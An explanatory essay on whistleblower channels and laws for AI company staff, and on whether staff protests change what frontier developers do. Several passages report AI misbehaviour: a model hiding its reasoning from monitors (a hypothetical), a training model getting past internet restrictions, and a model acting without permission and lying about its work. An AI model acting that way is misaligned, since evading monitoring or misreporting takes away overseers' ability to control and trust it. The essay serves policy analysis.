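None of this requires vague rules, though. Korbak wants companies to set out how staff may work with auditors, and in their letter he and his colleagues asked OpenAI to do so. A company could list the topics that are off limits, approve a messaging system, and name someone who can quickly authorise exceptions. Someone other than the managers an employee has criticised could decide whether the employee's warning broke the rules. Staff would still sometimes misjudge what they could say, but they would know whom to ask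 first.

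## What reporting channels and laws protect someone who speaks up?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. Someone who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous has much less protection, because it is generally legal to keep training a model that seems dangerous.

Suppose a researcher called Ruth works for OpenAI in San Francisco, on a project that most of her colleagues can't see. (She and the project are invented.) The model has started to hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it, and she believes further training could produce a model nobody can control. As far as she knows, OpenAI hasn't broken any law. She wants to show the evidence to someone who can stop the training run, and she wants to keep her job.

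### Raising the concern inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers any good-faith concern that one of the company's models could harm customers, other people or society. The person raising it needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, and it counts deliberately isolating someone as retaliation.

OpenAI would like a researcher with a safety concern to discuss it with colleagues first, because judging a safety question takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify her. But on a small secret project, the content of her report might still identify her.

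OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, assigns someone to gather documents and interview people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the report raises a safety concern, Compliance discusses it with experts on the subject and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadlines for this second process and states that it isn't "a formal investigation".

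The safety review is also narrower than Ruth's concern. It is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If executives have already seen her test results and chosen to continue, Compliance can close the matter without deciding whether they were right. This makes some sense, since a compliance officer is in no position to overrule researchers on a technical question. But it means the process works best for a danger that senior people haven't heard about, and does little for an employee who thinks those people have made a bad decision.

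Ruth might get the faster process if she can describe the problem as an intentional violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies, which the company lists as misconduct. An employee who can show that a manager knowingly skipped a required test should therefore get an investigator and a deadline, but an employee who thinks the required tests are too weak gets neither.

The policy could also be used against Ruth. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. If she discusses her worry with an outside researcher on Signal, as one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had done, she may be investigated herself.

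### How good is OpenAI's policy?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and sent the company its criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new 13-page version wholly or partly meets 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI says it was already rewriting the policy when the criticisms arrived, so it's unclear how much difference they made.

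AIWI calls this the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer, though it had only one other policy to compare it with. AIWI is also generous in counting the two-day and 30-day deadlines as a major improvement, because they don't apply to a concern like Ruth's.

Several of the gaps AIWI still found would matter to her. She can't appeal the outcome, and she has no direct route to the board's safety committee. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from its lawyers and executives. It publishes nothing about how often staff use the system or what comes of their reports. It promises to get a person's consent before revealing their identity, but only in an appendix for the European Union.

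OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that a company policy doesn't usually create legal rights for at-will employees, so Ruth would probably need to rely on a law if OpenAI broke its promise.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee has to connect a concern to a commitment the company has made. This probably became harder in February 2026, when Anthropic removed commitments to pause development under certain conditions. A researcher can still say that Anthropic should stop training a model, but continuing to train it is now less likely to count as a breach.

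Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. AIWI thinks companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. This is a guess, since a company might have a good channel and see no reason to advertise it. But someone deciding whether to take a job at one of these companies can't find out how it would treat a warning.

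### Getting advice before going further

AIWI recommends that insiders see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even within the company. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit campaigning for a federal AI whistleblower law, which advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, and especially those run by a company's lawyers, because those lawyers have to act in the company's interest. OpenAI has partly addressed this objection by putting Compliance in charge of its internal reporting process.

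AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably try internal reporting first, so this doesn't show that it is the riskier choice. If, hypothetically, 95% of whistleblowers reported internally and made up 90% of the cases, the other 5% would be about twice as likely to end up in one.

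A lawyer can explain Ruth's contract but can't tell her whether the model is dangerous. For that, AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell her whether a certain kind of test is generally reliable, but would be less helpful if the answer depends on details of the hidden project. AIWI also offers legal defence grants and connects people with lawyers who work for free. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

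### Does California law protect her?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken the law, which most whistleblower laws do not. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

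Ruth first has to be a covered employee, which means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, finds this definition unclear. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. If Ruth tests the model for deception, she has a decent claim to be covered, but if she only keeps the training run going, she may not be. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

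OpenAI doesn't limit which staff can use its anonymous channel for these reports. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company treats everyone as covered, but a court might not. Contractors generally aren't covered, although frontier developers often use them to test models.

The danger also has to be big enough. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

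- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Ruth's worry fits the last of these. The law requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no minimum probability. A 2% chance of a million deaths might qualify, while a near certainty of 40 deaths would not. LawAI fears that this standard will discourage people from reporting, because the harm a new kind of risk could cause is very hard to estimate. Ruth doesn't have to be right, though, as long as her belief is reasonable.

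If SB 53 covers Ruth, she can report to a manager, another covered employee with authority to investigate, California's Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, and send whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in them. AIWI couldn't find the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, but the law still requires them. SB 53 could give Ruth regular replies, which OpenAI's own safety process doesn't promise.

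Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law overall but credits it for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

### If OpenAI dismissed her

Ruth would have to show it was more likely than not that her report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. That standard would help her a lot, because a company that refuses to explain what an employee did wrong will struggle to meet it. A judge could also temporarily block the dismissal, and would have to consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence.

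The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The prospect of having to produce its evidence in a lawsuit is more likely to deter it, if anything does.

These channels and laws could protect Ruth's job, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the training run. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

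### Looking for a broken law

OpenAI may have broken the law, though Ruth thinks it hasn't. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the framework promises a test before the company uses a model extensively, skipping that test violates the law. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk also violates it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

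A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. What Ruth has seen is quite close to this, so OpenAI may have to report it.

An older part of California's Labor Code, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or to a superior. Under it, Ruth wouldn't need to be a covered employee or show that more than 50 people were at risk. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation, so the state would have a reason to act. A researcher worried about a catastrophe may therefore do best to look for a missed test or a late report.

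Secrecy makes this harder, because Ruth may not know whether OpenAI has already reported the incident. LawAI argues that the law gives a company a reason to tell staff when it has reported an incident, so that they don't go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

These duties apply only to companies above certain thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. That count is probably out of date, because Anthropic and others have grown a great deal since then.

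### If she worked somewhere else

| Law | Does it protect a warning when nobody has broken a law? | Who can use it? | Whom can they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Managers, some colleagues, the state Attorney General, federal authorities |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | All employees | Superiors and government bodies |
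| New York, Labor Law 740 | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger to the public | Current and former employees and some contractors | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, on similar terms | Employees | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Usually not | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others | The company and authorities; the public in limited cases |
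| Britain, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | Workers | The employer and named regulators; others under stricter conditions |

Ruth would have clearer protection in New York, where, according to LawAI, reporting a significant danger to even one person can be protected. She would normally have to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless the danger was imminent and serious. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among states, with the others protecting only reports of broken laws. But in January 2025, Illinois extended its own law to cover reports of dangers.

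New York's Attorney General also invites AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct in confidence through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, staff will have more possible violations to report.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more kinds of people than the American laws and requires a company to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if the authorities failed to act in time. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool.

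The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law, so a researcher in OpenAI's Paris or Dublin office would have to connect her concern to such a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It is less clear how far this duty applies to a model the company has never put on the market. OpenAI promises its EU staff protection even when they are unsure whether a law applies.

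A researcher at Google DeepMind in London wouldn't have this difficulty, because British law protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. She would also need to show that reporting it was in the public interest, which shouldn't be hard if she feared a catastrophe.

### What federal law leaves out

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has passed separate laws for subjects such as aviation and finance, but most of them don't cover warnings about AI.

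The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report breaches of investment law, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on retaliation covers only those who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If Ruth found that OpenAI had misled investors and she told only her manager, she would have no claim under Dodd-Frank.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of suspected shareholder fraud, but mainly at listed companies. Anthropic's employees therefore gained this protection when its shares began trading in November 2026, while OpenAI's don't have it yet. The law could cover some safety concerns, because a company that knowingly hides a serious danger from its shareholders may be defrauding them. It wouldn't protect someone who reported a danger that their employer had described honestly.

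The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of these:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology;
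- a violation of federal law on AI;
- a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public.

Ruth could use the third of these without showing that more than 50 people were at risk. She would want evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and responded badly, so it would help if she had first raised her concern internally. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme for people who report investment fraud, it offers no financial reward, so a successful whistleblower could still lose valuable unvested shares.

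Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, though they want Congress to improve it. They point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to happen before someone may speak up. (Koch runs AIWI.)

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats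 will control both chambers of that Congress. This may not hurt the bill, since it has supporters in both parties, but Grassley, a Republican, will be in the minority.

### Would Anthropic's bill override state protections?

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI. The draft would require developers to maintain their own whistleblower protections. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) both report that it would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Neither lists protection against retaliation among the state rules it would override.

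The draft doesn't appear to cancel state whistleblower laws directly, but it could weaken SB 53's indirectly. The ban on punishing a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic danger would probably remain. The protection for reporting a violation of SB 53 would be much less useful if federal law replaced the duties SB 53 imposes on companies. Section 1102.5 would make up for some of this because it also covers violations of federal law, but how much would depend largely on whether the new federal duties were as strict as California's.

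CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* includes Anthropic's reply that its draft bill would give the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require independent evaluation. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the draft overrides state law more strongly than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and enforces less in return. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 20 October it would revise the draft. Critics were mainly angry that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, so the revision may not change the override of state law.

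The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Act spares laws that apply generally, which should include section 1102.5. The article also reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand. Her proposal would be the safest version for whistleblowers, at least in California and New York.

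Other states have struggled to pass similar laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. A state House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

### What about trade secrets?

Ruth can't explain the danger without describing how OpenAI trains the model, which is a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Ruth suspects no violation, she can't count on the immunity. If she is a covered employee, SB 53 bars OpenAI from enforcing a contract that stops her from making a protected report.

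A company can fairly object that laws like these put its most valuable information at risk. An employee might hand over far more than the regulator needs. Governments get hacked, and officials may later work for a competitor. A standard as loose as "substantial and specific danger" might also tempt an employee facing dismissal for poor work to file a safety report first.

Supporters can reply that SB 53 sends reports to officials and exempts those reports from public-records requests. The Attorney General may share them with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Employees must have reasonable grounds for a report, and a company can still dismiss someone whose poor performance is well documented. LawAI argues that the law protects whistleblowers too little, because it doesn't require the Attorney General to keep their identities confidential.

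The objection is strongest against letting staff take secrets to the press, which neither SB 53 nor the New York and Illinois laws protect. These laws also don't protect staff who talk to METR or another outside evaluator, even though evaluators may understand the evidence better than a state official would. A government could protect these conversations by naming approved evaluators, each bound to secrecy, who may receive protected reports.

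### If the project is classified

SB 53 would help Ruth less if the Pentagon were paying for her project and she had a security clearance. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

A separate federal statute, however, protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a member of Congress, an official who oversees the contract or a responsible manager at their own company. Ruth could therefore be better protected on a military project than on a commercial one, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI. Different rules cover work for the intelligence agencies, where complaints generally go through an inspector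 general to the intelligence committees in Congress.

These laws don't let her give classified information to anyone who isn't cleared to receive it. That rules out reporters and outside researchers, and may rule out most of OpenAI's Compliance team. She couldn't even tell her own lawyer in detail what the model had done unless the lawyer had a clearance. The government isn't allowed to withdraw her clearance to punish her for a protected report. But judges have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, so she would depend mostly on the inspector general for a remedy.

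## Does objecting or leaving change what a company does?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took several steps requested by worried staff. Both delayed training runs, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model it had planned to sell. But a company can have its own reasons for doing what its critics want, and managers would usually rather attribute such decisions to their tests than to a protest.

The table grades how well the evidence links some well-known decisions to pressure from staff.

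| Decision | What staff had done | What else might explain it | Link to staff pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google decides not to renew its Maven contract, 2018 | Thousands signed a letter; about a dozen reportedly resigned | Bad publicity | Strong |
| OpenAI brings Altman back, 2023 | Most threatened to quit | Investors wanted him back | Strong, but the protest wasn't about danger |
| OpenAI drops its non-disparagement clauses, 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign | Vox's story | Moderate |
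| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Hundreds signed the pacing petition | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Weak |
| Anthropic freezes training environments and delays pretraining, 2026 | Some signed the same petition | Flawed environments; security work | Weak |
| OpenAI backs binding rules, September 2026 | The petition; Coxon's resignation | Incidents, publicity and possible legislation | Weak |
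| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No known protest against this launch | Poor results in safety tests | None shown |
| OpenAI adopts new safety requirements, November 2026 | The petition; the dismissed researchers' letter | The Hugging Face attack | Weak |

### The training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two main reasons for the company's slowdown: the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Straight after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that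 run on 28 August, after adding new security requirements.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought staff were also a factor in OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports his argument that even more researchers would have left without it. That is plausible, but it's an outsider's guess about what would have happened.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had staff who had signed the petition and models that had broken into other organisations' systems. On 14 August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If the petition had been the main cause of OpenAI's pause, one might have expected Anthropic to respond more similarly. Anthropic did slow some work that year, but it froze its training environments about three months before the petition.

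Regulators don't seem to have forced OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the planned delay (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

The clearest link between an incident and a pause came on September 20, when a model in training got past a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

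### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November requirements

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model, because in tests it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that it would exceed its instructions.

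This may show what safety staff can achieve in their ordinary jobs, though it isn't evidence that protest works. Somebody had to design the tests, report a bad result shortly before a planned launch and persuade executives to act on it. If a company has already agreed on a standard, it can hold a model back without anyone threatening to resign.

Under the new safety requirements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases. It dates the changes to the Hugging Face attack and doesn't mention pressure from staff.

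The order of events rules out some other explanations. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued for structured safety documentation during training. It dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang three days later, so the idea can't have come from their October letter. Mills's report on anxious employees appeared six days after the November requirements, so it can't have prompted them.

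Staff could still have influenced the content. OpenAI says that, during training and before deployment, it now evaluates how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Korbak and Balesni had campaigned since 2025 to preserve that kind of monitoring. A company can keep using the ideas of people it dismisses, but OpenAI had other researchers working on monitoring, so it's hard to know how much Korbak and Balesni contributed.

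### Was it publicity?

Coxon resigned on 8 September. The next day, OpenAI called for binding federal safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. A company is unlikely to reverse its position on several bills overnight. Also, the day before Coxon quit, Pachocki had published his call for developers to slow down.

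Altman told a company-wide meeting that week that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with other developers. Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, write that employees' public warnings were "fueling anxiety" inside the companies. This is about the best evidence that managers were thinking about worried staff, though Ghaffary and Metz don't claim that the anxiety caused Altman's change of tone. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, so if it influenced OpenAI, the attention of lawmakers and the public may have mattered more than one researcher's departure from a rival.

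Anthropic was more clearly responding to publicity when it backed down over its draft federal bill. Wiblin explains that under the draft, the federal government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary took the case to a single court, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic promised a revision after the backlash. When Wiblin wrote, that revision would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model themselves. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep pressing the company.

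### Objections that changed nothing visible

Many objections have had no visible effect. OpenAI repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. Kalinowski's resignation didn't end OpenAI's Pentagon deal. More than 600 Google employees opposed classified military work at about the time Google reportedly signed an agreement to do it.

How much a company stands to lose may explain part of the difference. Google could give up Maven, a small contract by its standards, and OpenAI lost little by dropping its exit clauses. Refusing all classified work would mean losing a growing business to competitors. If this explanation is right, a company's willingness to make small concessions is weak evidence that it would abandon its best model.

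On the other hand, pressure sometimes works without outsiders ever hearing about the plan or the objection, because managers may quietly drop a plan when they expect a staff revolt.

### The arguments for staying and for leaving

The careers group 80,000 Hours makes the best-known case for working inside an AI company. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* argues that someone in the right role, such as alignment or security, can reduce risk, partly because of the company's resources, even if the company makes the world more dangerous overall.

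Critics can reply that safety work also helps the business. It makes a model easier to sell, and the presence of respected researchers reassures customers and recruits. If the company would have launched without these researchers, their main effect is a safer product. They bear more responsibility if their approval makes possible a launch that would otherwise have been unacceptable.

Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear losing talent if staff decide they are "the bad guys". But researchers who have resigned can no longer threaten to leave. Thirty researchers who agree in advance to leave if a company skips a particular safeguard would probably have more bargaining power than 30 who leave separately over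 two years.

A workforce can also combine leaving and objecting. When Coxon quit, he asked his former colleagues to reconsider their work, but he also suggested that they could use the moment "to call for different conditions", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and his post supporting Coxon's account of the danger carried more weight because he still worked there.

### What departures do to the people left behind

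Resignations can make a workforce less worried without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 staff think the work is too dangerous. Over a year, 12 of them leave, and so do 7 of the other 70. That leaves 81 people, 18 of whom are worried, so the worried share falls from 30% to 22%. After another year at the same rates, with no hiring, it would be 16%. (All these numbers are invented.)

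Hiring could reverse the fall, but only if an unusually high proportion of recruits were worried. To bring the share back to 30% in a workforce of 100, 12 of the 19 replacements would have to think the work too dangerous. If the recruits resembled the original staff, the share would recover only to about 24%. If the resignations put off worried applicants, so that only one recruit in ten was worried, it would be about 20%.

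Public reaction could work faster. If the departures and the coverage of them persuaded 7 of the 63 unworried people who stayed, 25 of the remaining 81 staff would be worried. That is 31%, a slightly higher share than before the departures.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. By Kokotajlo's count, almost half of its AGI safety staff left around 2024, yet 394 employees signed the pacing petition two years later. The comparison is imperfect because the company had grown and signing a petition is much easier than resigning. But evidently some employees were still worried after the departures.

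### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher who decides to reveal a secret could be wrong about whether it will help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the risk of someone making this mistake grows as more people are able to act alone.

Suppose 50 people know a dangerous training method that would do more harm than good if published. Each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication justified, and anyone who makes that mistake publishes. The chance that all 50 hold back is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 92%. In general, if each of *N* people has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

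The secret comes out in this example because the person most optimistic about disclosure decides for everyone, however sensible the average view is. Nobody involved is selfish or unusually careless. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the likely winner is whoever most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much.

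Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their evidence, or hold a vote and respect the result. If they can't talk to each other, each can consider what being the only one in favour would imply. In one version of the model, someone who shares the decision with three others should act only if their estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero, while someone deciding alone needs only a positive estimate.

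This is hard to apply in a closed team, because the 50 people may not know who the others are, and sharing their views with each other could break the rules.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a harder objection, the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. One answer is to imagine a wider vote that includes the public, but the public can't easily judge a secret it hasn't seen. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone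 did some good.

Staff at frontier developers may be deferential in that way too, given what an objector stands to lose. If fear stops nine in ten of the people who wrongly judge a disclosure justified, *p* falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 50 publishes falls from 92% to about 22%. The same fear would also stop people whose judgement was right. The errors aren't fully independent either, because colleagues read the same documents. If all 50 always made the same mistakes, the chance of disclosure would be only 5%, even without fear.

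The argument is strongest against publishing a dangerous method, which nobody can undo. It's a much weaker reason not to resign, sign a petition or report confidentially to a regulator.

### The same curse for developers

Suppose eight developers could each build a system that would cause a disaster, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. If one developer drops out for good, the chance falls only to 52%. This helps explain why Anthropic, when it withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, questioned the value of one developer pausing alone.

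But the calculation leaves out the effect a pause might have on other developers. A developer that stops and shares its evidence could make its rivals less likely to misjudge the danger. If that cut each remaining developer's chance of error from 10% to 5%, the overall risk would fall to about 30%. If developers want the system to be safe so that they can sell it, they will tend to err towards building it. With a 20% chance of error each, the overall risk for all eight is 83%.

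A developer that is ready to build what its rivals have declined to build should treat their refusal as evidence against its own judgement. The company that most underestimated the danger would probably also be confident that "only we can do this safely".

Letting developers vote wouldn't fully solve this. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can exclude people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, these would include researchers who refused to join a frontier developer, and arguably those who left. A national law could bind every company in one country, but whichever government is most optimistic might still let its own companies go ahead.

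A single developer's refusal can also block an agreement to slow down. If a worthwhile pause needs all eight developers to agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 57% chance of failing. Altman told his staff that some developers might not agree to a pause.

Strict silence would therefore keep overconfident employees from revealing dangerous methods, but it would also make it harder to stop a company that is overconfident itself. Staff may be the only people who can tell outsiders that their employer is about to build something its rivals have rejected. If they reported this confidentially to a government that also hears from those rivals, the government could compare the companies' judgements, with much less risk than publishing the method.
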